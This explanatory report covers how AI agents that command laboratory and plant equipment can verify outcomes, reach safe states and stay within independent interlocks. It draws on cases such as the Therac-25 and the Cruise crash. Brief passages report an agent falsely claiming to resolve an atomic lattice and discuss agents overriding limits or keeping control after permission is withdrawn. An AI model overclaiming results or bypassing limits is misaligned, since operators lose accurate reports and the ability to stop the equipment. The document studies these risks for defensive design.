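# Verifying Outcomes and Restoring Safe States When AI Agents Operate Physical Equipment

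## What changes when an agent's commands move equipment

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents act only on software, by editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Some now send commands to physical equipment, chiefly laboratory instruments and robots, and researchers are testing agents on chemical plants. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for programmable systems that sense or change the physical world, to distinguish them from the information technology of offices and data centres.

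A program that writes a number to a file can read the file back to confirm that the number is there. A program that writes "80" to a heater directly changes only a number in the heater's electronics. The temperature of the liquid also depends on the wiring, the metal, the fluid and how the last person to handle the apparatus left it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of learned systems that run experiments, therefore distinguishes the commanded, realized and observed conditions. The realized condition is the physical condition that exists after a command. It can't be read directly, so an agent has to rely on evidence from sensors, some of which is poor.

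### A job with two commands

Suppose someone tells an agent to heat a stirred vessel to 80 °C and then add 50 mL of a reagent. The vessel holds a litre of watery liquid at 20 °C, with a 500-watt heater to warm it and a temperature probe in the liquid. A pump draws the reagent from a bottle through a valve and a thin tube. The agent sends one command to set the temperature and another to dispense the reagent, and the equipment acknowledges both. Any of the following faults could still be present.

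| Fault | Signal that returns to the agent | What is true of the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck shut | "Open" command accepted, pump finished | No reagent has arrived, and pressure is building in the line |
| Reagent bottle empty | Pump finished its programmed turns | The pump has delivered air |
| Line partly clogged | Pump finished | Some unknown part of the 50 mL has arrived |
| Probe hanging above the liquid | Temperature still below 80 °C | The liquid has passed 80 °C and the heater is still on |
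| Probe resting on the heated wall | 80 °C reached | Most of the liquid is cooler |
| Stirrer stalled | Stirrer switched on, 80 °C reached | Hot and cold zones, with the reagent sitting where it landed |

Faults like these are common in laboratories. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) examines the Opentrons OT-2, a cheap pipetting robot widely used in academic laboratories. As shipped, the robot doesn't monitor what it draws up or dispenses, detect liquid levels, or report any errors except software exceptions. Its log therefore doesn't record a partial dispense, an air bubble or a missing pipette tip. Pipetting robots from Hamilton and Tecan track pressure in the pipette, but they cost $100,000 to $300,000.

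The consequences are worse in a self-driving laboratory, where software picks each experiment based on earlier results. A missed dose there becomes a false data point, which influences what the robot does next. Slower problems add to this. In their survey of such laboratories, *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that instruments drift, reagents vary from lot to lot, and the same nominal recipe can give different results depending on sequence and timing.

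### From goal to vessel and back

A request becomes a command, which passes through a driver and a controller to an actuator that changes the physical state. A sensor then measures that state and returns a reading to the agent. Each of these links can fail in a different way.

The agent first turns the goal into commands. In doing so, it can pick the wrong vessel or unit, or add the reagent before the liquid is hot. It can also issue a valid command but misjudge its physical effect. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents prepare the very sharp metal tip that a scanning tunneling microscope moves over a surface to image single atoms. One step is to shake the tip against the sample. An agent chose to ramp up gradually to the shaking strength, which made each shake far longer than it had planned,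 and the operator had to correct it.

The command then reaches a driver, software that translates general commands into those of one device and can refuse values outside its limits. Refusals are relatively benign failures because the agent finds out about them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent made 465 tool calls during its main campaign on a real laboratory instrument, and six kinds of automatic check refused or deferred 12 of them. Three were repeats of an identical call, and three would have spent budget twice on a sample already in the queue. The checks also stopped a resubmission that arrived while the instrument was running under the vendor's own software. Lost connections are harder to deal with. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes a remote agent controlling a laboratory robot, lists a dropped device and a timed-out sensor as typical transient faults.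 If the reply to the dispense command never arrives, the agent cannot tell from the silence whether the pump ran, and sending the command again might deliver 100 mL.

The next component is the controller, the device or program that compares a measurement with a setpoint (the value it must reach and hold) and adjusts the equipment to close the gap. A setpoint may not reach the device even when the server reports success. The OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write* sets out how a program writes values through OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment. Sometimes the server passes a value to an intermediate system and gets no confirmation that the device accepted it. The server should then return a success code that marks the write as unverified. The code's name begins with "Good", so software that checks only for good or bad will treat the write as finished. When a request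 contains several values, some writes can succeed while others fail. The order of the writes is not defined, and the program that sent the request is responsible for any rollback. An agent that put "heat" and "dispense" into one request would therefore have no assurance that the heat came first.

The controller drives an actuator, a device that changes the physical world on command, such as a valve, heater, pump or motor. Cheng and colleagues report that the motor carrying their microscope tip across the sample jammed. Nobody had told the agent about the jam, and it guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it commanded longer moves. It later recognized that it could not tell how far the motor had gone from the number of steps it had commanded. Even after the operator disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage, three commands of 2,000 steps each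 moved the tip about 6.5 nanometres, or roughly twenty atomic spacings.

A working actuator does not guarantee the right physical state either. The pump still turns when its bottle is empty. Anthropic reports that researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide its model Claude to recognize that errors from foaming protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs. Sometimes the outcome is unpredictable. One of the microscope agents applied two identical voltage pulses, 5 volts for a thousandth of a second, to reshape the tip. The first left the tip with several points, and the second sharpened it.

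Sensors provide feedback, but each measures only one quantity at one place. The probe hanging in air is the most dangerous fault in the table because the controller, driver and agent can all respond correctly to a reading unrelated to the liquid. Xu and colleagues make the same point about dosing, where a balance measures delivery but a camera view of a robot near a vessel may not.

The reading still has to reach the agent in time, and the agent has to interpret it. Engineers test this part of a system, among others, by fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults to see whether they are detected and handled. Cheng's team secretly bent a microscope tip. The agent first claimed that it could resolve the atomic lattice, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent later noticed the recurring trouble and stopped after trying every procedure it had, but it never worked out that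 the tip was bent. A human expert then took over and could not get a full lattice image either, so the readings may not have been enough for anyone to identify the cause.

### Four claims about one command

When someone says that the dispense command "worked", they may be making any of four claims:

1. The command was accepted. A return code is enough to show this.
2. The device moved. A position switch on the valve or a rotation counter on the pump gives evidence.
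3. The intended state was reached. The vessel now contains 50 mL more reagent, and the liquid is at 80 °C throughout.
4. Nothing else changed. No reagent leaked onto the bench, the heater did not scorch the liquid at the wall, and the vessel next door is as it was.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A false accept occurs when a check passes even though the action failed. An easy way to cause one is to treat a return code or a pump counter as proof of delivery.

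Simple physics can often expose the mistake. Warming a litre of water from 20 to 80 °C takes about 250 kilojoules, which a 500-watt heater needs at least eight minutes to supply. If the probe reads 80 °C after two minutes, it is probably touching the wall. Adding 50 mL of reagent at 20 °C should lower the temperature of the hot liquid by almost 3 °C before the controller corrects it, so no dip suggests that nothing arrived. The difference between a measurement and the value expected from a model or balance is called a residual. These two residuals need no extra sensor, but they are fairly crude, since a 40 mL dose would produce a dip only about half a degree smaller than a full one.

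The claim that nothing else changed is the hardest to support because it concerns things not mentioned in the request. For example, a probe in the vessel cannot detect a puddle under the bench.

### The layers of plant control

Process plants had stuck valves and bad probes long before AI agents existed, so their designers built in several layers of control that do not all fail together. In the example, the regulating controller holds the liquid at 80 °C. If the temperature reaches 85 °C, an alarm calls a human operator, who can lower the setpoint or stop the job. At 95 °C the system trips, meaning it automatically moves to a safe state because a measurement has crossed a limit. A safe state is a predefined condition of the equipment in which a hazard is controlled and can stay controlled for a stated time. Here, the heater might be off, the pump stopped and the stirrer still turning. The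 last layer is a mechanical relief valve, which opens under pressure without software or electricity.

In a plant, a safety instrumented system carries out the trip. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators and performs no other function. If it shared a probe with the regulating controller, misplacing that probe would disable both. Plants also use interlocks, which are fixed rules enforced outside the agent that block or force an action when a stated condition holds. An interlock on the example vessel could keep the reagent pump off unless the stirrer is turning.

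The simulated plant in *OperAItor* (2026) makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour and has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of working and standby pumps, and 11 independent safety functions. The agent works as a supervisor above all of these.

An agent usually changes a setpoint or starts a spare pump and leaves the rest to ordinary controllers, partly because language models are slow. A temperature controller may make a correction every second or faster, while a language model can take many seconds to produce a decision. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) adds that a language model placed directly inside a fast feedback loop offers no guarantee of stability or of staying within limits. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) give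 the agent one of the human operator's tasks, deciding how to recover when a fault falls outside the plant's programmed logic. The agent only proposes actions, and a separate validator checks every proposal before anything moves. Other designs route commands through a digital twin, a simulation that is kept synchronized with particular equipment and lets people try actions before carrying them out. The agents in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) receive events and issue control commands through such a twin.

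Government guidance is more conservative than any of these designs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It divides a plant into numbered levels: field devices at 0, local controllers at 1, operator screens and local supervision at 2, site-wide supervision at 3, and business networks at 4 and 5. It places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on exported data, whereas an agent that writes setpoints acts at about level 2. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A supervisory agent is compatible with the advice on safety decisions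 only if the trip system works the same whether the agent is right, wrong or disconnected.

A laboratory bench may have far less protection than an industrial plant. Often the only protections are a controller, perhaps a cut-out on the heater, and a person who might be in the room.

### No saved version of the vessel

If an agent ruins a file, a programmer can restore a saved copy identical to the original. An agent can also restore the vessel's old setpoint in a moment, but the litre of liquid will take much longer to cool, and cooling will not reverse whatever happened to it at 80 °C. A protein that heat has unfolded may stay unfolded, and reagent that has mixed and reacted cannot be reused. Samples are also limited, and every pump stroke and valve cycle wears the parts a little.

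*LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemical laboratories, identifies this irreversibility as a limit on how reliable robots can be in that setting. An agent can often still take a compensating action, which is a new action that repairs or contains the effect of one that cannot be undone. For example, it can dilute an overdose, but this leaves a larger volume, a different concentration and less solvent on the shelf, so the original experiment is still lost.

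Even stopping equipment takes time. Setty and colleagues used a camera system to pause their pipetting robot after a suspected failure, but the robot halted only at the next boundary in its protocol, about 13 seconds later on average. In that time, a pump running at 1 mL per second would deliver a quarter of the example's dose. Software records can also hide the physical effects of a partly completed run. After a crash or restart, the system in *La Agente Óptima* marks every unfinished run as failed and requires the agent to submit it again. This rule is sensible, but any liquid already dispensed is still in its vial.

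### Where agents operate equipment in late 2026

Agents have done more real work on laboratory instruments than on any other equipment. Cheng's microscope trials ran from 15 to 27 July 2026. In two of them, agents prepared a usable tip in 71 and 116 minutes with no human message after the opening prompt, and a human expert verified both results. Papers on the laboratory robot and the instrument campaign described above followed in September and November. Other agents have run measurements on particle accelerators, electron microscopes and superconducting quantum devices. These are research demonstrations, and most used a single apparatus with its builders nearby.

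Wider use depends partly on common drivers. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for such drivers, to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Early users include the quantum-computing company QuEra, which tried it on a laser system. The standard was not yet open source. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that equipment without a programming interface cannot connect to the standard in its current form.

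According to the same announcement, Doosan Robotics was testing the standard on its industrial robot arms for quality checks and for coordinating several robots, and Universal Robots, another arm maker, had early access and intended to add support.

The use of agents in process plants is further behind. By 2025 language-model agents had supervised a single temperature loop in a laboratory and dealt with a clogged pipe in a small mixing module. The plant-wide trials published in August and November 2026 used simulated plants, where a wrong command does no physical damage and the experimenters can rerun the same fault as often as they like.

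## Defining success and choosing safe states before work begins

Before an agent sends either command to the vessel, someone has to write down what would count as success. An outcome specification does this for one action. It lists the conditions that must hold at the start, the target and its tolerance, a deadline, the measurement used to judge success, the quantities that must not change, and what to do if the result is unclear. The example below covers both commands of the heating-and-dosing job. The vessel has a cooling jacket and is closed, so the liquid can pass 100 °C without boiling away.

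| | Heat the liquid | Add the reagent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | One litre in the vessel, stirrer turning, probes submerged | Liquid at 80 ± 2 °C for the past two minutes, stirrer turning, cooling water available, at least 100 mL in the bottle |
| Target and tolerance | 80 ± 2 °C throughout the liquid | 50 ± 1 mL delivered to the vessel |
| Deadline | Between 8 and 15 minutes after the command | Within 2 minutes of the command |
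| Deciding measurement | Two probes at different depths, both in range for two minutes | Weight gained by the vessel, from a balance underneath it |
| Must not change | Weight of the vessel, temperature of the vessel next door | Liquid stays between 75 and 85 °C, tray under the bench stays dry |
| If unclear | Heater off, stirrer on, no dosing, call a person | Heater and pump off, valve closed, stirrer and cooling on, no second dose, call a person |

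Heating has an earliest time as well as a latest one, because a result in under eight minutes would point to a misplaced probe.

The tolerance depends on how much error the chemistry allows, but the instrument's accuracy limits how tight it can be. Suppose a 50 mL dose of reagent should weigh 50 g, with a tolerance of 1 g either way, and the balance is accurate to within 0.5 g. The dose is certainly within tolerance only if the reading is between 49.5 and 50.5 g, and certainly outside it only if the reading is below 48.5 or above 51.5 g. Other readings are inconclusive. If the balance could be wrong by a full gram, only a reading of exactly 50 g would pass, and the owner would need a better balance or a looser tolerance.

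A result is also unclear if the reading never arrives or if two measurements disagree, such as when the balance shows 50 g but the temperature never dipped. Software that allows only "pass" and "fail" has to record these cases as one or the other. Recording them as failures risks a double dose, though it may look cautious, because the obvious response to a failed dose is to add another.

Writing all this down first also stops the agent from picking whichever reading looks best afterwards.

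*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, expresses similar conditions mathematically. It describes the laboratory by a state x, a list of every relevant temperature, pressure, position and stock of material, and allows only states where every function in a set satisfies cᵢ(x) ≤ 0. For the vessel, one function could be the temperature minus 95 °C and another the volume minus 1.2 litres. Each action follows a fixed sequence. The agent creates a request, and the system reads the current state and locks the equipment, simulates the action, tests the result against the constraints, carries out the action and confirms the new state.

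The sequence is modeled on a database transaction, and a failure at any step leads to an "aborted" state with a rollback. That works well until execution. Once reagent is in the vessel, though, "aborted" has to mean a specific physical condition that an engineer chose beforehand.

### Choosing a safe state

The two "if unclear" entries in the specification lead to different safe states because the hazard changes when the reagent goes in. Before that, the vessel holds hot water, which cools by itself once the heater is off. Afterwards, the reaction may release its own heat, which turning off the heater won't stop.

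To choose a safe state, an engineer looks at the energy and material still in the equipment, such as heat, pressure, raised weights, moving parts and unreacted chemicals, and works out what each will do over the next minute, hour and night if nobody intervenes. Some hazards fade on their own, but others stay controlled only while powered equipment, such as a stirrer, keeps running. If the stirrer's battery lasts 30 minutes, the state is safe for 30 minutes, and someone must decide in advance what happens after that.

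Switching everything off can be the wrong safe state. In a reactor that needs cooling and stirring, cutting all power stops the cooling while the reaction continues. Without stirring, the reagent may also settle in a layer and react slowly. If someone restarts the stirrer an hour later, the reagent mixes all at once and releases heat far faster than the cooling can remove it.

It's often possible to make the safe state less demanding before the job begins. Heating the 1.05 litres of mixture from 80 °C to the danger point of 110 °C takes about 130 kilojoules. If the whole dose can release only 100 kilojoules, the reaction alone cannot heat the mixture to 110 °C, even with no cooling. If it can release 300 kilojoules, the agent could add the reagent in five portions of 10 mL and wait for each to react, so that the unreacted reagent in the vessel can never release more than about 60 kilojoules.

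A robot that stops or loses power can also drop its load or fall over. Most industrial arms have brakes that clamp the joints when power fails, but these don't grip the load, so a vacuum gripper that loses its pump can drop whatever it is carrying. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a legged robot that freezes mid-stride and falls over.

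Equipment can be within every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. A vessel at 94 °C and climbing is within a 95 °C limit, but no valve will act quickly enough to keep it there. *Safe-SDL* therefore defines a "safety envelope" that includes only the states from which some permitted action can still keep the system within its limits. A safe state should lie well inside that envelope, and the equipment has to start moving towards the safe state before it leaves the envelope.

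### Valves and motors without power

Whoever bought a plant's valves has already chosen part of its safe state. Many plant valves are moved by compressed air working against a spring. If the air or the control signal is lost, the spring moves the valve to a fixed position. A fail-open valve suits cooling water, and a fail-closed valve suits steam, fuel or reagent. A third type stays in its last position, which makes sense if both extremes would do harm, as on a line where full flow would flood one unit and no flow would starve another.

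"Fail" here means the loss of air or power. A jammed valve won't move to its fail position. Even a valve that does move there may have no supply behind it. If the same power cut stops the cooling-water pump, the fail-open valve on the vessel's jacket will open, but no water will flow through it.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines with motors, defines three stop categories. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) illustrates them with examples.

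- Category 0 removes power from the actuators at once. The machine coasts, drops or brakes by itself. A fire calls for this.
- Category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it. In a cold rolling mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension, the drives first reduce the tension gradually. Cutting the power immediately would leave the sheet taut and liable to break.
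- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on afterwards, for example to keep hydraulic oil circulating.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Which one is safer depends on what the machine does without power. On the example vessel, a category 0 stop would shut off the heater and pump, which is good, but also the stirrer, which may not be.

### Hold, stop and abort

Stop categories describe what happens to the motors, but batch plants also need terms for what happens to the job. ISA-88, the standard for batch control, distinguishes holding, stopping and aborting. A hold takes the process to a condition from which it can continue. A stop ends the run in an orderly way, and an abort ends it quickly, without those orderly steps. The process engineer writes the logic for each stage, so holding the vessel halfway through a dose could mean stopping the pump and closing the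 valve while the stirrer and temperature control keep running.

Packaging machines use a related scheme called PackML, set out in ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015), which aims to be consistent with ISA-88. The OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* separates PackML pauses by cause. A machine goes to Held for an internal cause, such as running low on material, and to Suspended for an external one, such as a blockage further down the line. A suspended machine typically restarts without an operator once the external condition clears, so Suspended is a bad state for an agent to choose before asking a person to look inside the machine. Held is better but not sufficient, because a held machine may still "dry-cycle", or run without product.

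The Aborted state is stricter. According to the OPC Foundation's *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType*, the aborting logic brings the machine to a rapid safe stop, and the machine can leave the state only after manual intervention and an explicit "Clear" command. Pressing the emergency stop makes the separate safety system trip the machine and also sends a signal that starts the abort. The software state therefore follows the emergency stop and does not replace it.

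Anyone connecting an agent should check which machine states each command works in. The 2015 PackML report doesn't define a transition to Holding for a machine that is starting up or already suspended, so a "hold" command that worked in every test during normal production may have no defined effect during start-up. The OPC Foundation added transitions to Holding from both states for possible future versions.

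### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

Automated vehicles can't simply remove power either, since a car that stops dead on a motorway may cause a crash. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope.

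The robotaxi company Cruise had a graded set of such responses, described in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. A car with a tolerable fault in a safety system could finish its current trip under tighter limits but got no new trips. A more serious malfunction made the car pull over and park. If it partly lost its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering out of high-risk places such as intersections, and if it lost that system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. This is a sensible design, and other equipment could also limit its movement according to how much of it still works.

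On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car struck her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again at 1.83 seconds to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The car had misjudged where it hit the pedestrian. Its laser sensors could detect little of her just before contact, so the collision detector placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The programmed response to a side collision was milder, a move to the outermost lane followed by a stop. The car was already in the outermost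 lane, but an error in its map made that position appear unacceptable.

None of the car's systems detected that a person was underneath, although her legs were visible to a side camera. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the motion, and the mismatch between wheel speeds eventually moved the car to a lower fallback state 5.8 seconds after impact. It came to a final stop at 8.8 seconds. Koopman writes that without this lucky side effect, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

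Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. The timing favours his view, since the car waited only a twentieth of a second when help was a few seconds away. Exponent itself concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Waiting also carries a risk, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, and Cruise had drawn heavy criticism when its stalled cars blocked streets.

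These reports have limits as evidence. Exponent worked from data that Cruise provided, and the published version has large redactions. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm behind the accompanying report had both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. However, the account of the pull-over is damaging to Cruise, which makes it easier to believe.

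Moving to a safe state is itself an action with preconditions. It happens just after something has gone wrong, when the system's information about its surroundings is least reliable. An agent that suspects a spill and automatically drains the vessel could pump hot liquid through the leaking joint. If reaching the safe state involves movement, the designer should identify what evidence would show that the movement is safe and provide a stationary alternative for when that evidence is missing.

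### Exit states for withdrawn authorization

A machine may also have to stop when it has no fault and poses no hazard, because its action is no longer authorized. An operator may revoke an agent's permission because the plan has changed, or the permission may expire. In November 2026, Gill-Lakhowal argued in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define approved exit states for this situation. Interrupting a physical action halfway can create a new risk. Existing arrangements such as PackML states, ISA-88 logic and valve fail positions may already supply a suitable exit, but Gill-Lakhowal wants teams to verify that these arrangements cover every case.

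*ARC-2* (2026), from the same month, makes a similar argument with a robot that is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot stops the instant it loses permission, the patient is left suspended. *ARC-2* proposes withdrawing the robot's full authority but letting it continue slowly, within tighter limits, until the patient is back in a supported position. It cites the EU AI Act, which requires a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state".

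In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator whose operator closes the dumping site while the machine is carrying soil there. When nothing interrupted the machine, it dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres on the closed site. They compared two ways of stopping it: freezing the commanded position immediately, and following a calculated path that slowed the machine smoothly and curled the bucket back to keep the soil in.

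Even for a single machine doing a single job, the best way to stop depends on the phase. When the loaded arm was frozen mid-swing, the swing motor hit its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the arm swung back by as much as 24.9° and took 6.3 seconds to settle. With the planned stop, the motor needed at most 74% of its nominal torque, and the arm swung back only 0.05° and settled within 2.1 seconds. During dumping, freezing was better, letting at most 0.24 cubic metres fall on the closed site, compared with 0.33 for the planned stop.

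With the planned stop, the arm could travel another 33° before stopping, a drawback that the torque figures don't reflect. If the operator revoked permission because someone had walked into that arc, freezing might be better despite the back-swing. The simulation also paused the excavator while the software calculated the stopping path, which typically took about 0.14 seconds, but a real machine would keep moving during that time.

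If someone withdraws permission because the agent is behaving strangely, allowing it to "finish the current step safely" would let it keep controlling the equipment. The simplest solution is for fixed logic to carry out one of a few exits that a person approved in advance, while blocking the agent's commands from reaching the actuators.

Commands issued before a stop must not run after it, either. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes control software for a navigating robot that labels each command with the version number of the permission under which the robot's planner issued it. Revoking or replacing a permission raises the number, which invalidates any commands still in the queue. After a protective stop, the robot can move again only after the stop has been cleared, the system has updated its picture of the surroundings, and a new permission has been issued. For the vessel, this would prevent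 a dose queued before a pause from running as soon as the pause ends.

*Physical AI* separates three achievements that people often confuse: removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions in which the task is possible, and continuing the task. An exit state only removes the immediate hazard. For example, a vessel may be safe at 40 °C with half its reagent but useless for the experiment.

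Gill-Lakhowal proposes withdrawing the authorization at random points in a job and comparing the equipment's response with the approved exit plan, a test that a laboratory could adopt fairly cheaply. The records should include who approved each exit and how long the withdrawal took to reach the actuator.

### A time budget for the vessel

That delay matters because a safe state is useful only if the equipment can reach it in time. Suppose the reagent is in the vessel, the heater is already off, and the reaction is heating the liquid by 1.5 °C per minute, which corresponds to about 110 watts. All numbers here are illustrative.

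The liquid is at 80 °C and will take 20 minutes to reach 110 °C, where a dangerous decomposition begins. The process trips at 95 °C, so the agent and its human supervisor have only 10 minutes to solve the problem before it trips. The remaining 10 minutes are reserved for the trip system to act.

Other delays take up most of the 10 minutes. For example, the jacket needs time to cool before the liquid stops warming. A human has the remaining time to reply.

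| Stage | Time taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid warms from 80 °C to the alarm at 85 °C | 3 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Probe catches up, software takes repeat readings | 30 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Agent examines the data and proposes a response | 1 min | 4 min 50 s |
| **Human reads the proposal and replies** | **2 min** | 6 min 50 s |
| Cooling valve opens | 10 s | 7 min |
| Jacket cools and the temperature stops rising | 2 min | 9 min |
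| Margin for error | 1 min | 10 min |

Two minutes is enough time for an operator at the screen to respond, but not for a researcher who is at lunch. Lowering the alarm to 82 °C would add another two minutes but cause more false alarms.

Unfortunately, the constant 1.5 °C per minute is optimistic. Reactions speed up as they get hotter, and a common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles every 10 °C. Ignoring heat losses, the time in minutes to reach a temperature T is then

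t = (10 / (1.5 × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−(T − 80)/10)).

This gives 6.2 minutes to the trip and 8.4 minutes to the danger point. Only about 3 minutes 25 seconds remain between the alarm at 85 °C and the trip, but the other stages in the table need 4 minutes 40 seconds, so there is no time to ask anyone. The interval between the trip and the danger point also shrinks from 10 minutes to just over two, which is barely longer than the jacket takes to respond. An engineer who saw this would lower the trip temperature.

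The budget has to cover the fastest fault that could plausibly happen, and a stuck heater can be faster still. If the 500-watt heater sticks on, it warms the liquid by almost 7 °C per minute even without any reaction. The alarm sounds after 44 seconds, and the liquid reaches the trip temperature about a minute and a half later. No combination of language models and people can reliably respond that fast, so the heater needs an automatic cut-out.

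*Physical AI* recommends a safe waiting behaviour whenever a human reply could take longer than the remaining margin. For the reaction, a fixed rule could stop the pump and open the cooling valve as soon as the repeat readings confirm the alarm, before the agent has finished reasoning or anyone has answered. If the temperature rises at a constant 1.5 °C per minute, the liquid would then peak at 89 °C. With the accelerating reaction, it would peak at about 92 °C, still below the trip temperature, provided that the jacket can remove roughly 260 watts. The researcher would not have to respond immediately, as long as the cooling water and the stirrer keep running.

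## Limits and interlocks that do not depend on the agent

A rule that opens the cooling valve at the alarm helps only if the agent can't overrule it. An agent that has misread a situation will often misjudge the limits too, because it relies on the same readings and reasoning for both. If it has decided that the probe is faulty, for example, ignoring a high temperature will seem reasonable. Writing "never exceed 95 °C" into its instructions doesn't solve this, since the agent still has to apply the instruction to the right vessel and trust the probe. A limit outside the agent can simply compare a reading or a command with a fixed number, then refuse the command or cut the power.

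### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known case of software replacing hardware protection. It could treat a patient with a beam of electrons, or fire a far stronger electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient would receive an enormous overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits to prevent this. The Therac-25's designers left most of them out and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines.

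Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's standard investigation, published in 1993, traced two of the accidents to fast typing. In one, an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the program registered the correction, so the turntable went to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The radiation overwhelmed the detectors, and the console showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. The operator took this for an underdose and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam again.

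The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault as the Therac-25, but there it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, and nobody was hurt. The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance of the Therac-25's computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. The eventual corrections to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam without the software.

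The Therac-25 ran a fixed program that its makers could test for years, yet it still failed on a sequence of keystrokes that nobody had tried. Testing is even less adequate for an agent, which produces new sequences every day. An interlock doesn't have to be mechanical. It can be a small program on a separate controller, provided that the agent can't change it and it keeps working when the agent's software fails.

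### Limits in the driver

The driver is a natural place to enforce limits, since commands pass through it on their way to the device. Under Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), each driver offers simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set it). Whoever installs a device adds tags, which are plain-language notes about things the code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. From these the driver generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

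Listing a limit doesn't enforce it, because an agent can read the file and still send a forbidden value. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) states that MHS enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. A QuEra press release (2026) words this a little more loosely, saying that agents operate within the declared limits "by default". Someone can usually change a default, so an owner should find out who can change this one, and whether the agent can.

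Enforcement in the driver matters even more because an MHS agent can write code files that chain many driver commands and run faster than the agent could reason. Nobody reviews the individual commands in such a run, but the driver can still check each one if the code can reach the device only through the driver.

The limit values also need checking. Users can write the tags alone or let an agent interview them about their equipment. If the driver takes its enforced limits from that text, a typo or an agent's misunderstanding could become the limit. A simple test is to send a command just above each limit, with the equipment in a condition where that value would do no harm, and confirm that the driver refuses it.

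Outsiders can't yet judge how good the enforcement is. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a company blog post, Anthropic had not published the specification as of 29 August 2026, and a licence, conformance tests and a written security model were also missing. Anthropic intends to make the standard open source after the preview and to release safety findings with it. Laboratories already have other standards for connecting instruments, notably SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a 2026 blog essay, relays a complaint that SiLA 2 can't express physical safety limits for each of a device's functions. The critics are proposing a rival protocol, but if they're right, machine-readable limits are one of the more useful things MHS could add.

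The only published test of these protections comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. They then induced six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- an unreachable device
- an active emergency stop

noze reports that the system blocked all six faults before any device moved. This is the right behaviour to test, although six successes are a small sample. All six faults were present before the job began, so a check at the start could catch them. A plate that slips out of the gripper halfway across the bench is harder to handle, because the arm is already moving and someone must have decided beforehand where it should stop.

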